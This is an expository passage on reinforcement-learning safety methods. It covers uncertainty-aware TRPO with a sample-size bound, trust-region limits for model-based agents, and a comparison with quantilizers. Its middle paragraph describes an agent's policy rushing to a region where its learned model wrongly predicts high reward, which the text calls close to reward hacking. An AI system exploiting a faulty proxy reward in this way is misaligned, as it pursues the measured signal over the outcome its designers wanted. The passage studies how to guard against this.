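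Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, bring this kind of confidence to TRPO. TRPO estimates the direction of each update from a sample, and a small sample can point the wrong way. They add a penalty for this noise, so that the lower bound on improvement holds with probability at least 1 − α over the sample, apart from errors of approximation. The penalty is proportional to R, where

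R² = ( d + 2√(d · log(1/α)) + 2 · log(1/α) ) / n

for a policy with d parameters and n samples. With 10,000 parameters and α = 0.05, bringing R down to 1 takes about 10,350 samples. Lowering α to 0.001 raises this only to about 10,540, so the cost depends almost entirely on the number of parameters. The reward in this bound is whatever the agent trains on, and the noise it covers is the sampling error in one update. It doesn't cover chance within the finished policy's runs or an error in the proxy.

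Delgrange and colleagues address a problem closer to reward hacking, in which a learned model acts as a faulty proxy for the environment's own reward. Their agent learns a model of its environment, including the rewards, and can use it to plan. In their example, the current policy rarely visits one region, so the model predicts a reward of 20 there when the actual rewards are negative. A policy that is optimal in the model goes straight to that region.

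They propose keeping every action's new probability between 2 − C and C times its old one, for some C between 1 and 2, and keeping the model accurate on the current policy's behaviour. They prove that a large enough improvement in the model is then also an improvement in the environment. This guarantee applies to the true return only if the environment's reward is the true one. Because the cap applies to each update, repeated updates can still make a rare disaster common, as with PPO's clipping, so single runs don't get the protection a quantilizer would give them.
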